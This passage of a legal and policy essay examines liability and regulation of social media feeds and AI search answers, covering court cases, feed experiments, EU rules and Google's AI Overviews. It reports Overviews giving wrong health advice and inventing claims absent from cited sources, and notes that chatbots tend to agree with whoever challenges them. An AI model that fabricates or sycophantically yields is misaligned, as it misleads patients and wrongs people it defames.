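The US Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) is the strongest judicial statement in the platforms' favour. In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for aiding and abetting the attack, partly because their algorithms had matched ISIS material with the users most likely to be interested in it.

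All nine justices rejected the claim. MTSU's *Twitter v. Taamneh* quotes Justice Thomas calling the recommendation algorithms "merely part of that infrastructure" through which all content passes. As the parties had presented them, the algorithms were "agnostic as to the nature of the content". The companies' relationship to the attack was "highly attenuated", and the family had not alleged that the gunman or ISIS used the platforms to plan it. Howe (2023) explains in *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content* that if so weak a connection were enough, the companies would effectively have been liable for every ISIS attack anywhere.

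That conclusion seems right on those facts, but it does not settle other cases about feeds. Unlike a negligence claim, an aiding-and-abetting claim requires conscious, culpable participation in someone else's wrong. Howe reports that Justice Jackson, who agreed with the result, called the opinion "narrow in important respects".

The comparison with infrastructure is also doubtful. Lawfare criticises the opinion for making platforms sound like phone companies, even though they remove posts and ban users. A phone company also doesn't choose who calls its customers next. And an algorithm that ignores the subject of a post can still favour some subjects over others. In the three-post example, the formula contained nothing about politics, but a higher weight for replies put the political argument first.

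Other courts have protected platforms on different grounds. After a racist gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022, victims' families sued several platforms for recommending material they say radicalised him. A divided state appeals court ruled against the families in *Patterson v. Meta*. According to Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect* (2025), the majority held that ranking is both publishing, which Section 230 protects, and an editorial decision, which the First Amendment protects. Under that reasoning, a platform is protected whether the feed is its own speech or someone else's.

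The majority did not find *Anderson* persuasive, and Goldman (2025) notes in *Social Media Services Aren’t Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting* that most courts outside the Third Circuit agree with the majority. In *M.P. v. Meta*, for example, a federal appeals court rejected claims by the child of a hate crime victim over how Facebook's algorithm "sorts, arranges, and distributes third-party content" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Wins Section 230 Suit Brought by Hate Crime Victim’s Child*, 2025). The Buffalo families have appealed to New York's highest court, where TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, filed a brief in August.

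| Case | What the feed did, or allegedly did | Last human act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell inquest | Gave a depressed girl long runs of posts about self-harm | She ended her life | The content contributed to her death; no ruling on liability |
| *Anderson* | Recommended a dangerous stunt to a child | She copied it | Claims over the recommendation can proceed |
| *Taamneh* | Matched ISIS material with interested users | A terrorist attacked a nightclub | Too remote for aiding and abetting |
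| *Patterson* | Recommended racist material to a future gunman | He murdered ten people | Section 230 and the First Amendment bar the claims |

Hart and Honoré's test would produce much the same pattern, but the *Patterson* court did not rely on it. The court's reasoning about Section 230 would also protect TikTok in Nylah's case, even though she was ten and did not understand the danger.

### The 2026 trials over social media addiction

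Thousands of American lawsuits now avoid some of these problems by targeting the apps' design instead of particular posts. Young people, school districts and state governments claim that companies designed their apps to encourage compulsive use, with features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which loads new posts endlessly.

The first of these cases to go to trial ended in March 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. The verdict came a day after one against Meta in New Mexico, which Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) describes as historic.

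The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people, and Meta blamed the woman's difficult home life for her problems. Under California law, negligence need only be a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. The jury could accept that her home life had hurt her badly and still find the companies liable. Neither the verdict nor the coroner's conclusion about Molly Russell means that social media was the main cause of the harm.

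Goldman objects to the whole approach because he thinks the plaintiffs' alleged addiction is always to content that other people posted, so Section 230 should usually apply. He has a point, since few teenagers would scroll for hours through boring posts. But a platform could switch off autoplay without removing or reordering any posts, so a claim about autoplay can be separate from a claim about content. A claim about ranking is much harder to separate from content, because the harm depends on which posts the algorithm showed.

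The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta and Google appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026; *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

The plaintiffs in a second Los Angeles trial, which began in late October, were two teenagers, aged 16 and 18, who said they had started using YouTube as early as age three and the other platforms at about nine. All four companies settled with them. Meta reached its last settlement on 30 October, two days after jury selection began. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported on 2 November that Snap had settled. CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026) notes that Alphabet, YouTube's owner, and TikTok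 had already settled.

The largest deals were with governments. In August, Meta agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory over harm to teenagers, and promised to change how Instagram and Facebook work for them. The settlements ended a federal trial early, before Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was due to testify, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A New Mexico judge's $25 billion penalty against Meta in October is separate, because it was for misleading users about privacy and hate speech.

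The changes promised in the settlements may protect more teenagers than a single verdict would. But a settlement contains no finding on causation, so these cases give courts little guidance on how to separate a feed's effect from everything else in a teenager's life.

### What field experiments have found

In Myanmar, more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled a military campaign that began in August 2017. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred, and the company accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. Amnesty International concluded in 2022 that Facebook's algorithms had actively promoted posts against the Rohingya. A system that rewards engagement could well promote such posts, but investigators had no comparable country without the algorithm, so they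 could not measure how much of the violence it caused.

Experiments can make that kind of comparison, though for milder outcomes. Most measure affective polarisation, or how much people dislike supporters of the other political party. In the usual survey, people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and researchers measure the gap between the two ratings.

During the 2020 US election campaign, researchers working with Meta changed the feeds of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users for about three months. Some users saw the newest posts first, some saw no reshared posts, and others saw fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. According to Stray and colleagues, the studies, published in 2023, found no detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. Many people took this as evidence that the algorithm had little political influence.

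Later experiments on X complicated that conclusion. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rerank users' feeds for ten days. Showing fewer posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party reduced polarisation by about 2.1 points. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports that showing more of these posts increased polarisation.

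Gauthier and colleagues (2026) switched X users between the platform's algorithmic and chronological feeds for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on some issues, such as the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. People who moved away from it did not shift back comparably. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. If so, the 2020 experiments may have missed an effect because their participants had already used algorithmic feeds for years. Switching in either direction had no significant effect on affective polarisation.

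In the largest of the newer experiments, by Stray and colleagues, a browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 users to their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

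On average, the alternatives reduced the gap between the two ratings by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with a long-term rise in American polarisation of about 0.6 points a year, so the reduction would reverse about two and a half years of that rise. They found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

| Platforms | What changed | Duration | Effect on affective polarisation |
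|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram (2020) | Chronological order, no reshares or fewer like-minded sources | About three months | None detected |
| X (Piccardi and colleagues) | Fewer or more hostile political posts | Ten days | About 2 points, down or up |
| X (Gauthier and colleagues) | Algorithmic ranking switched on or off | Seven weeks | None detected |
| Facebook, Reddit and X (Stray and colleagues) | Five alternative rankings | Up to six months | Down 1.5 points |

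These results conflict less than they seem to. A chronological feed removes the algorithm but still shows whatever the user's contacts post, including plenty of hostility. The two experiments that reduced polarisation changed the mix of posts directly. The existing algorithm may therefore polarise people little more than a chronological feed does, and a better algorithm may still make them less hostile. A regulator deciding what platforms should do needs to compare the existing algorithm with a better one as well as with a chronological feed.

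The positive result from Stray and colleagues is fragile, however, because they tested ten main outcomes and the effect on polarisation only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. But the experiment may have understated what a platform could achieve by changing everyone's feed, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and people do most of their scrolling on phones.

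Participants who saw the alternative rankings reported slightly worse experiences on social media. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit, but about 20 seconds a day more on X. A company might lose some business by choosing a less divisive ranking, but the loss looks small.

### Small effects across a billion people

Nobody would notice a change of 1.5 points out of 100 in one person, whose answer could easily vary by more than that from day to day, but the same change across a billion people could matter a great deal.

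Suppose people's hostility follows a bell curve, and those more than three standard deviations above the average are the most likely to threaten or attack their opponents. In a population of a billion, about 1.35 million people would be that hostile. Stray and colleagues measured an overall reduction in polarisation of 0.027 standard deviations. If a feed instead raised everyone's hostility by that amount, about 125,000 more people would exceed that threshold.

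That number depends on the assumption that the whole curve moves together. An average can also rise because many moderate people become slightly more hostile while the most hostile don't change, in which case almost nobody new would cross the line. Giving hostile answers in a survey is also very different from committing violence.

Experiments of this size cannot settle whether a feed causes rare harms. If a feed seriously harmed one user in 100,000, it would harm 10,000 people in a billion. Among 9,386 participants, researchers would expect about 0.09 cases, so they would probably see none. They would probably get the same result if the feed were harmless, or if it saved one user in 100,000 by leading them to help.

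A large audience multiplies any effect a feed has, but it is not evidence of harm. It gives regulators a reason to examine the largest platforms first and to require them to share the data researchers need to look for rare harms.

### Listing feeds as high-risk or regulating by audience

In June 2023, the European Parliament approved a proposal to list the recommender systems of very large social media platforms as high-risk under the AI Act, but later dropped it. The Act's ban on manipulation could still cover a feed in extreme cases, but most duties for large feeds come from another EU law, the Digital Services Act of 2022. Colorado's new law on automated decisions excludes content recommendations and sets no comparable duties for them.

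The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each year, these platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to elections, children and mental health. They must reduce those risks, for example by changing how they rank posts, and pay for an independent audit. They must also offer a feed that does not use profiling, and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

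Parliament's proposal would have covered only platforms already designated as very large under the Digital Services Act. The two methods therefore differ mainly in what they require.

| | High-risk listing in the AI Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules apply to | The recommender system | The whole service, including autoplay and notifications |
| Main check | Compliance before release, then monitoring | Yearly risk assessment and audit |
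| Role of people | Staff must be able to oversee and stop the system | Users can choose a feed without profiling |
| What the company must show | That the system meets set requirements | That it has identified and reduced risks to society |

High-risk status would have brought some benefits, such as detailed records for investigators to examine after a death. But the AI Act's duties suit software that makes or supports individual decisions that a person can review, such as whom to interview. Nobody can review the billions of rankings that a platform produces every day. Accuracy tests could also miss the problem, since the algorithm that recommended the video to Nylah predicted her interest correctly.

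The Digital Services Act is a better fit because it covers the combined effect of a service on its users. A platform has to consider whether long runs of sad posts harm teenagers, even if each post is lawful. The number of users, which is not a factor in the AI Act's high-risk list, determines which platforms have the heaviest duties. The Commission also does not have to prove that a feed caused a particular death, which a bereaved parent would have to prove in court.

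The Commission has used the law against addictive design. In 2024 it opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos, because TikTok had launched it without first assessing the risks. TikTok agreed that August to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently. In February 2026, the Commission issued a preliminary finding that the design of TikTok's main app broke the law. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system, and said TikTok had not properly assessed how these could harm users, including children. TikTok rejected the finding.

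The Commission had opened that investigation two years earlier, and such a case could last long enough for a ten-year-old to become a teenager. The law also depends heavily on companies' assessments of their own services. The companies have the best data on how ranking changes affect people, but they also have a reason not to look too closely for harm. Auditors and outside researchers can challenge an assessment only if the platform gives them enough data.

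Audience size is an imperfect measure too. A forum with 200,000 users, most of them teenagers with eating disorders, could do more harm per person than a video platform with 100 million users. The Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest platforms to protect children, but the forum would not have to assess its systemic risks every year or pay for an audit.

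## Search results and AI summaries

A search engine, like a social media feed, ranks pages that other people wrote, but it does so in response to a user's question. With a traditional list of links, the user chooses a page, judges its source and compares it with others. Google's AI Overviews do much of this for the user by providing a written answer above the links. Google's language model, Gemini, generates the answer from web pages that the search software has found, and the answer usually links to some of them. Both displays are advisory because the user still decides what to do, but an Overview leaves the user fewer choices to make before that decision.

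Suppose 1,000 people search for whether a herbal supplement is safe to take with their medicine. Four of the top five pages correctly warn against it, and the fifth says it is safe. If each person reads one page at random, about 200 get the wrong answer. If they all read the same AI summary instead, nobody is misled when it matches the four correct pages, but all 1,000 are misled when it repeats the fifth page's claim. Over many such questions, summaries would mislead fewer people if they were wrong less than 20% of the time. But someone who opens two pages may notice that they disagree, and a summary can leave that disagreement out.

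### The Guardian's investigation

In January 2026, The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that Google's AI summaries had wrongly told pancreatic cancer patients to avoid fatty food. Standard guidance recommends the opposite, and specialists warned that following the summary could make patients more likely to die, according to Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Other summaries gave false information about liver function tests or incorrectly listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer.

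Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026) notes that when a cancer charity repeated the same search, it got a different summary based on different sources. This makes errors hard to report, since whoever investigates the complaint may never see the answer that misled the patient.

Google replied that the vast majority of its Overviews were factual and about as accurate as its featured snippets, passages quoted from a single web page. It also argued that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the summaries linked to reputable sources, according to Search Engine Journal. A screenshot could unfairly omit a warning further down, but a worried patient might also stop reading before reaching it.

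Google then removed some of the health summaries, as Gregory (2026) reported on 12 January in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*. Gregory's later article, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, criticised how little prominence the company gave to warnings that its medical answers may be wrong.

### How accurate the summaries are

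The Guardian's examples cannot show how common such errors are. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sending Google 3,611 questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and each has a marking scheme written by physicians.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Questions that produced an Overview | 96.4% |
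| Available points earned for accuracy | 54.2% |
| Available points earned for completeness | 21.6% |
| Emergency questions answered with suitably urgent advice to get care | 94.9% |
| Overviews containing a specific wrong or harmful claim that physicians had warned against | 22.2% |

The accuracy score looks worse than it is, because 89% of the lost points were for missing information. The last figure covers only the 2,065 Overviews for which physicians had anticipated a particular error. Overviews with such an error make up about 13% of all those Agnoli and colleagues graded. One such error was advice to check a patient's blood every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days.

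A language model did the marking, though in a test sample its marks matched physicians' marks slightly more closely than the physicians' marks matched each other. The marking schemes were designed for somewhat longer chatbot answers, which may have lowered the completeness scores. The main results were similar for shorter questions, which are closer to ordinary searches.

Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the pages cited in Overviews supported only about 57% of the cited statements they could check. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages. Of all statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation. Among Overviews for high-risk questions, 17.6% had no sources, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions.

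An unsupported statement can still be true, and Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate than the others. This may be because Gemini relies more on what it learned in training than on the pages it cites. A reader who finds that the links support an answer has still learned little about whether it is right. The links seem to let the reader check the answer, but they may have little to do with how the software produced it. The same may be true of the explanations that FDA expects from exempt software for doctors.

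Google's comparison of AI Overviews with featured snippets is not very reassuring. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, examined 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. When both appeared on the same page, their information was inconsistent in 33% of cases. Only 11% of Overviews and 7% of snippets included medical safeguards.

### How often people open the sources

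*Google Users Are Less Likely to Click on Links* (Chapekis and Lieb, Pew Research Center, 2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. When a page had a summary, they clicked a link inside it in only 1% of visits.

Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question than for others, so the summaries may not explain the whole difference. Someone who asks for the boiling point of water, for example, has little reason to click anything. The 1% figure suggests that few people compare a summary with its sources, even when the links are beside it, but it does not mean that the other 99% believed the answer or acted on it.

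### Experiments with the order of links

Researchers worried about the influence of search engines long before AI summaries. In *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) and Its Possible Impact on the Outcomes of Elections* (2015), Epstein and Robertson reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. The American participants used a mock search engine to read about two candidates for prime minister of Australia. They could all open the same pages, but pages favouring one candidate came first for some people and pages favouring the other came first for others.

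The number of people who supported the favoured candidate rose by about 37% in the large American experiment and by about 11% among Indian voters during a real election campaign. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), a later study by the same two researchers with Lazer and Wilson, found a rise of 39%, which fell to 22% when the page carried a warning about bias and to 14% when the warning was more detailed.

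The American figures are a poor guide to real elections because few participants knew anything about the Australian candidates, and a single search session supplied nearly all their information. The smaller Indian result is more realistic, although those voters also used a mock search engine with deliberately biased rankings.

The order of the links may also matter less than the mix of pages people read. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws and colleagues (2021) gave people search results on debated topics. The results were balanced overall and varied only in which side came first. The order made no measurable difference to how much people changed their minds. If the mix matters most, a summary could have more influence than a ranking, because it determines what the reader sees from every source.

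A list of links can mislead people even if no one has manipulated it. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett et al., 2024) reports experiments in which people judged recent news articles, some after being encouraged to search online. In one of the experiments, searching made people 19% more likely to rate a false article as true. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned unreliable sites, which happened more often when they pasted in the article's headline. Leaving readers to compare sources therefore protects them only if their searches return reliable ones.

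### Experiments with AI answers

Newer experiments compare links with written answers. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti and colleagues asked people to research cars using either a traditional search engine or one based on a language model. People using the language model finished faster and did about as well on routine questions. They did much worse on a question that the model got wrong, which suggests that many did not check its answer. Highlighting figures with lower model confidence helped people notice the mistakes.

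Melumad and Yun (2025) report in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search on Depth of Learning* that people learned less deeply from AI answers than from links. In one experiment, everyone used Google, but some people read an AI Overview and others used the links. Those who read the Overview later wrote thinner advice on the subject. That loss is modest compared with the harm from following dangerous medical advice, but it resulted from changing only how the same search engine displayed its results.

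Citations may make the problem worse. Agnoli and colleagues refer to research in which people trusted a language model's answers more when the answers included citations. If few people open the links, a citation can make a wrong answer more persuasive without making anyone more likely to catch the error.

### Whether a summary is Google's own statement

Two related German publishers sued Google after its AI Overviews associated them with subscription scams. When someone typed one company's name, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The Overviews presented the scams as real, described the supposed methods and advised readers on what to do. They had mixed in information about unrelated businesses, and none of the linked pages connected those businesses to the publishers.

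German courts normally treat a search engine as an indirect contributor to what other websites publish, so it has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. But in an interim judgment of 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held Google directly responsible for its AI Overviews because they were Google's own statements. Gemini had organised and evaluated the sources in new words and added claims that the sources did not contain.

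Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges compared an Overview to a newspaper's front page, where a publisher can be liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. They added that an Overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. This seems right, and the Pew figures suggest that hardly anyone checks.

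The court also reasoned that Google could compare an Overview with its sources, and that people need some kind of search engine to use the internet but don't need Overviews. If Google were not responsible, the publishers could have no remedy, because they could not sue the linked websites for claims those sites had never made. The EU's Court of Justice saw a similar gap in protection in the SCHUFA case.

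The judgment leaves some doubt about whether Google must check an Overview before anyone reports a problem. The judges considered limiting the duty to reported problems, but they did not have to decide because the publishers had reported theirs. Security Management reports that Google has announced an appeal and that the court refused to give the AI's statements free-speech protection.

Other German courts are moving in the same direction. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists related rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and notes that the Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In September 2026 a court in Aachen applied the Munich reasoning to AI Mode, the part of Google's search that generates longer answers. AI Mode had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor, and Google had refused to act on his complaint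 (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*).

Comparing an AI's answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, is a better way to check for mistakes than asking the AI about a complaint. The Aachen judges thought Google could easily have discovered the mistake by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, but chatbots often agree with whoever is talking to them. A chatbot that agrees with a truthful doctor might also agree with a fraudster who wants a true report removed.

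### The American lawsuits

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that customers cancelled contracts after Google searches led them to believe the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general. No such lawsuit existed, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google had waited too long to move the case out of state court, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports.

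James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, alleges that an Overview described him as serving a life sentence and cited a Wikipedia article that did not contain that claim. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Keene filed an amended complaint in October, alleging that the false statements had continued.

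The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google, saying its earlier chatbot, Bard, falsely accused him of sexual assault. Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), in July. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she relied on ordinary defamation law and left the new questions about AI for later.

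None of these rulings establishes that Google defamed anyone. But if Keene's allegation is true, Google would find it hard to argue under Section 230 that the words were someone else's, because nobody at Wikipedia wrote them.

The harm in defamation usually passes through someone else's decision. Wolf River's customers chose to cancel, but defamation law would not treat their choice as an intervening act that excuses the publisher of the false claim. Hart and Honoré's test leads to the same result, because the customers did not know the claim was false.

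### ChatGPT as a search engine

While Google added written answers to its search engine, OpenAI added web search to its chatbot. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. It is the first AI chatbot in that group, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). Its search function has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for the heaviest duties. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* reports that the Commission's reason was that ChatGPT responds to users' questions, including by searching the web.

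OpenAI has about four months to prepare for the yearly risk assessments and other duties. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December as the deadline.

It is less clear how far the duties extend to answers ChatGPT gives without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and that the chat function might count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must also assess. That would be sensible, because a user can ask about a medicine in the same box and get an answer from web pages or from the model alone, and following a wrong answer is equally dangerous in both cases.

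### When only the display changes

Google can show the same person three different displays for the same question about a medicine.

| Display | Who chooses the sources | Who compares them | Whose words the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of links | The reader, from Google's ranking | The reader | The websites' |
| Featured snippet | Google | Nobody, unless the reader opens other pages | One website's |
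| AI Overview | Google | Google's software | Google's, according to the Munich court |

A risk tier for "search engines" would be the same in all three rows. Neither the AI Act's high-risk list nor Colorado's new law covers general search. Suppose people act on 5% of the wrong answers they find through links and 15% of those they read in a summary. If nothing else changed, switching from links to summaries would triple the expected harm without changing Google's legal category.

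A tier based on display would have to keep up with frequent changes. Google withdrew some health summaries within days of the Guardian's report, and it could restore them just as quickly. The Digital Services Act handles this better than a fixed product category would, because very large services must also assess their risks before they launch a feature likely to affect them critically. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, AlgorithmWatch is already using the Act's data access for researchers to study whether Overviews take readers away from news sites.

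Whether a search engine shows a list of links or an AI summary is only a rough guide to how people will behave. Someone who always trusts the first link uses a list much as others use a summary. A summary could also set out where its sources disagree and leave the reader to choose. Google could test which design leads more people to follow wrong answers by randomly showing users different versions and measuring how often they open a second source, though it would still have to ask them what they did next.
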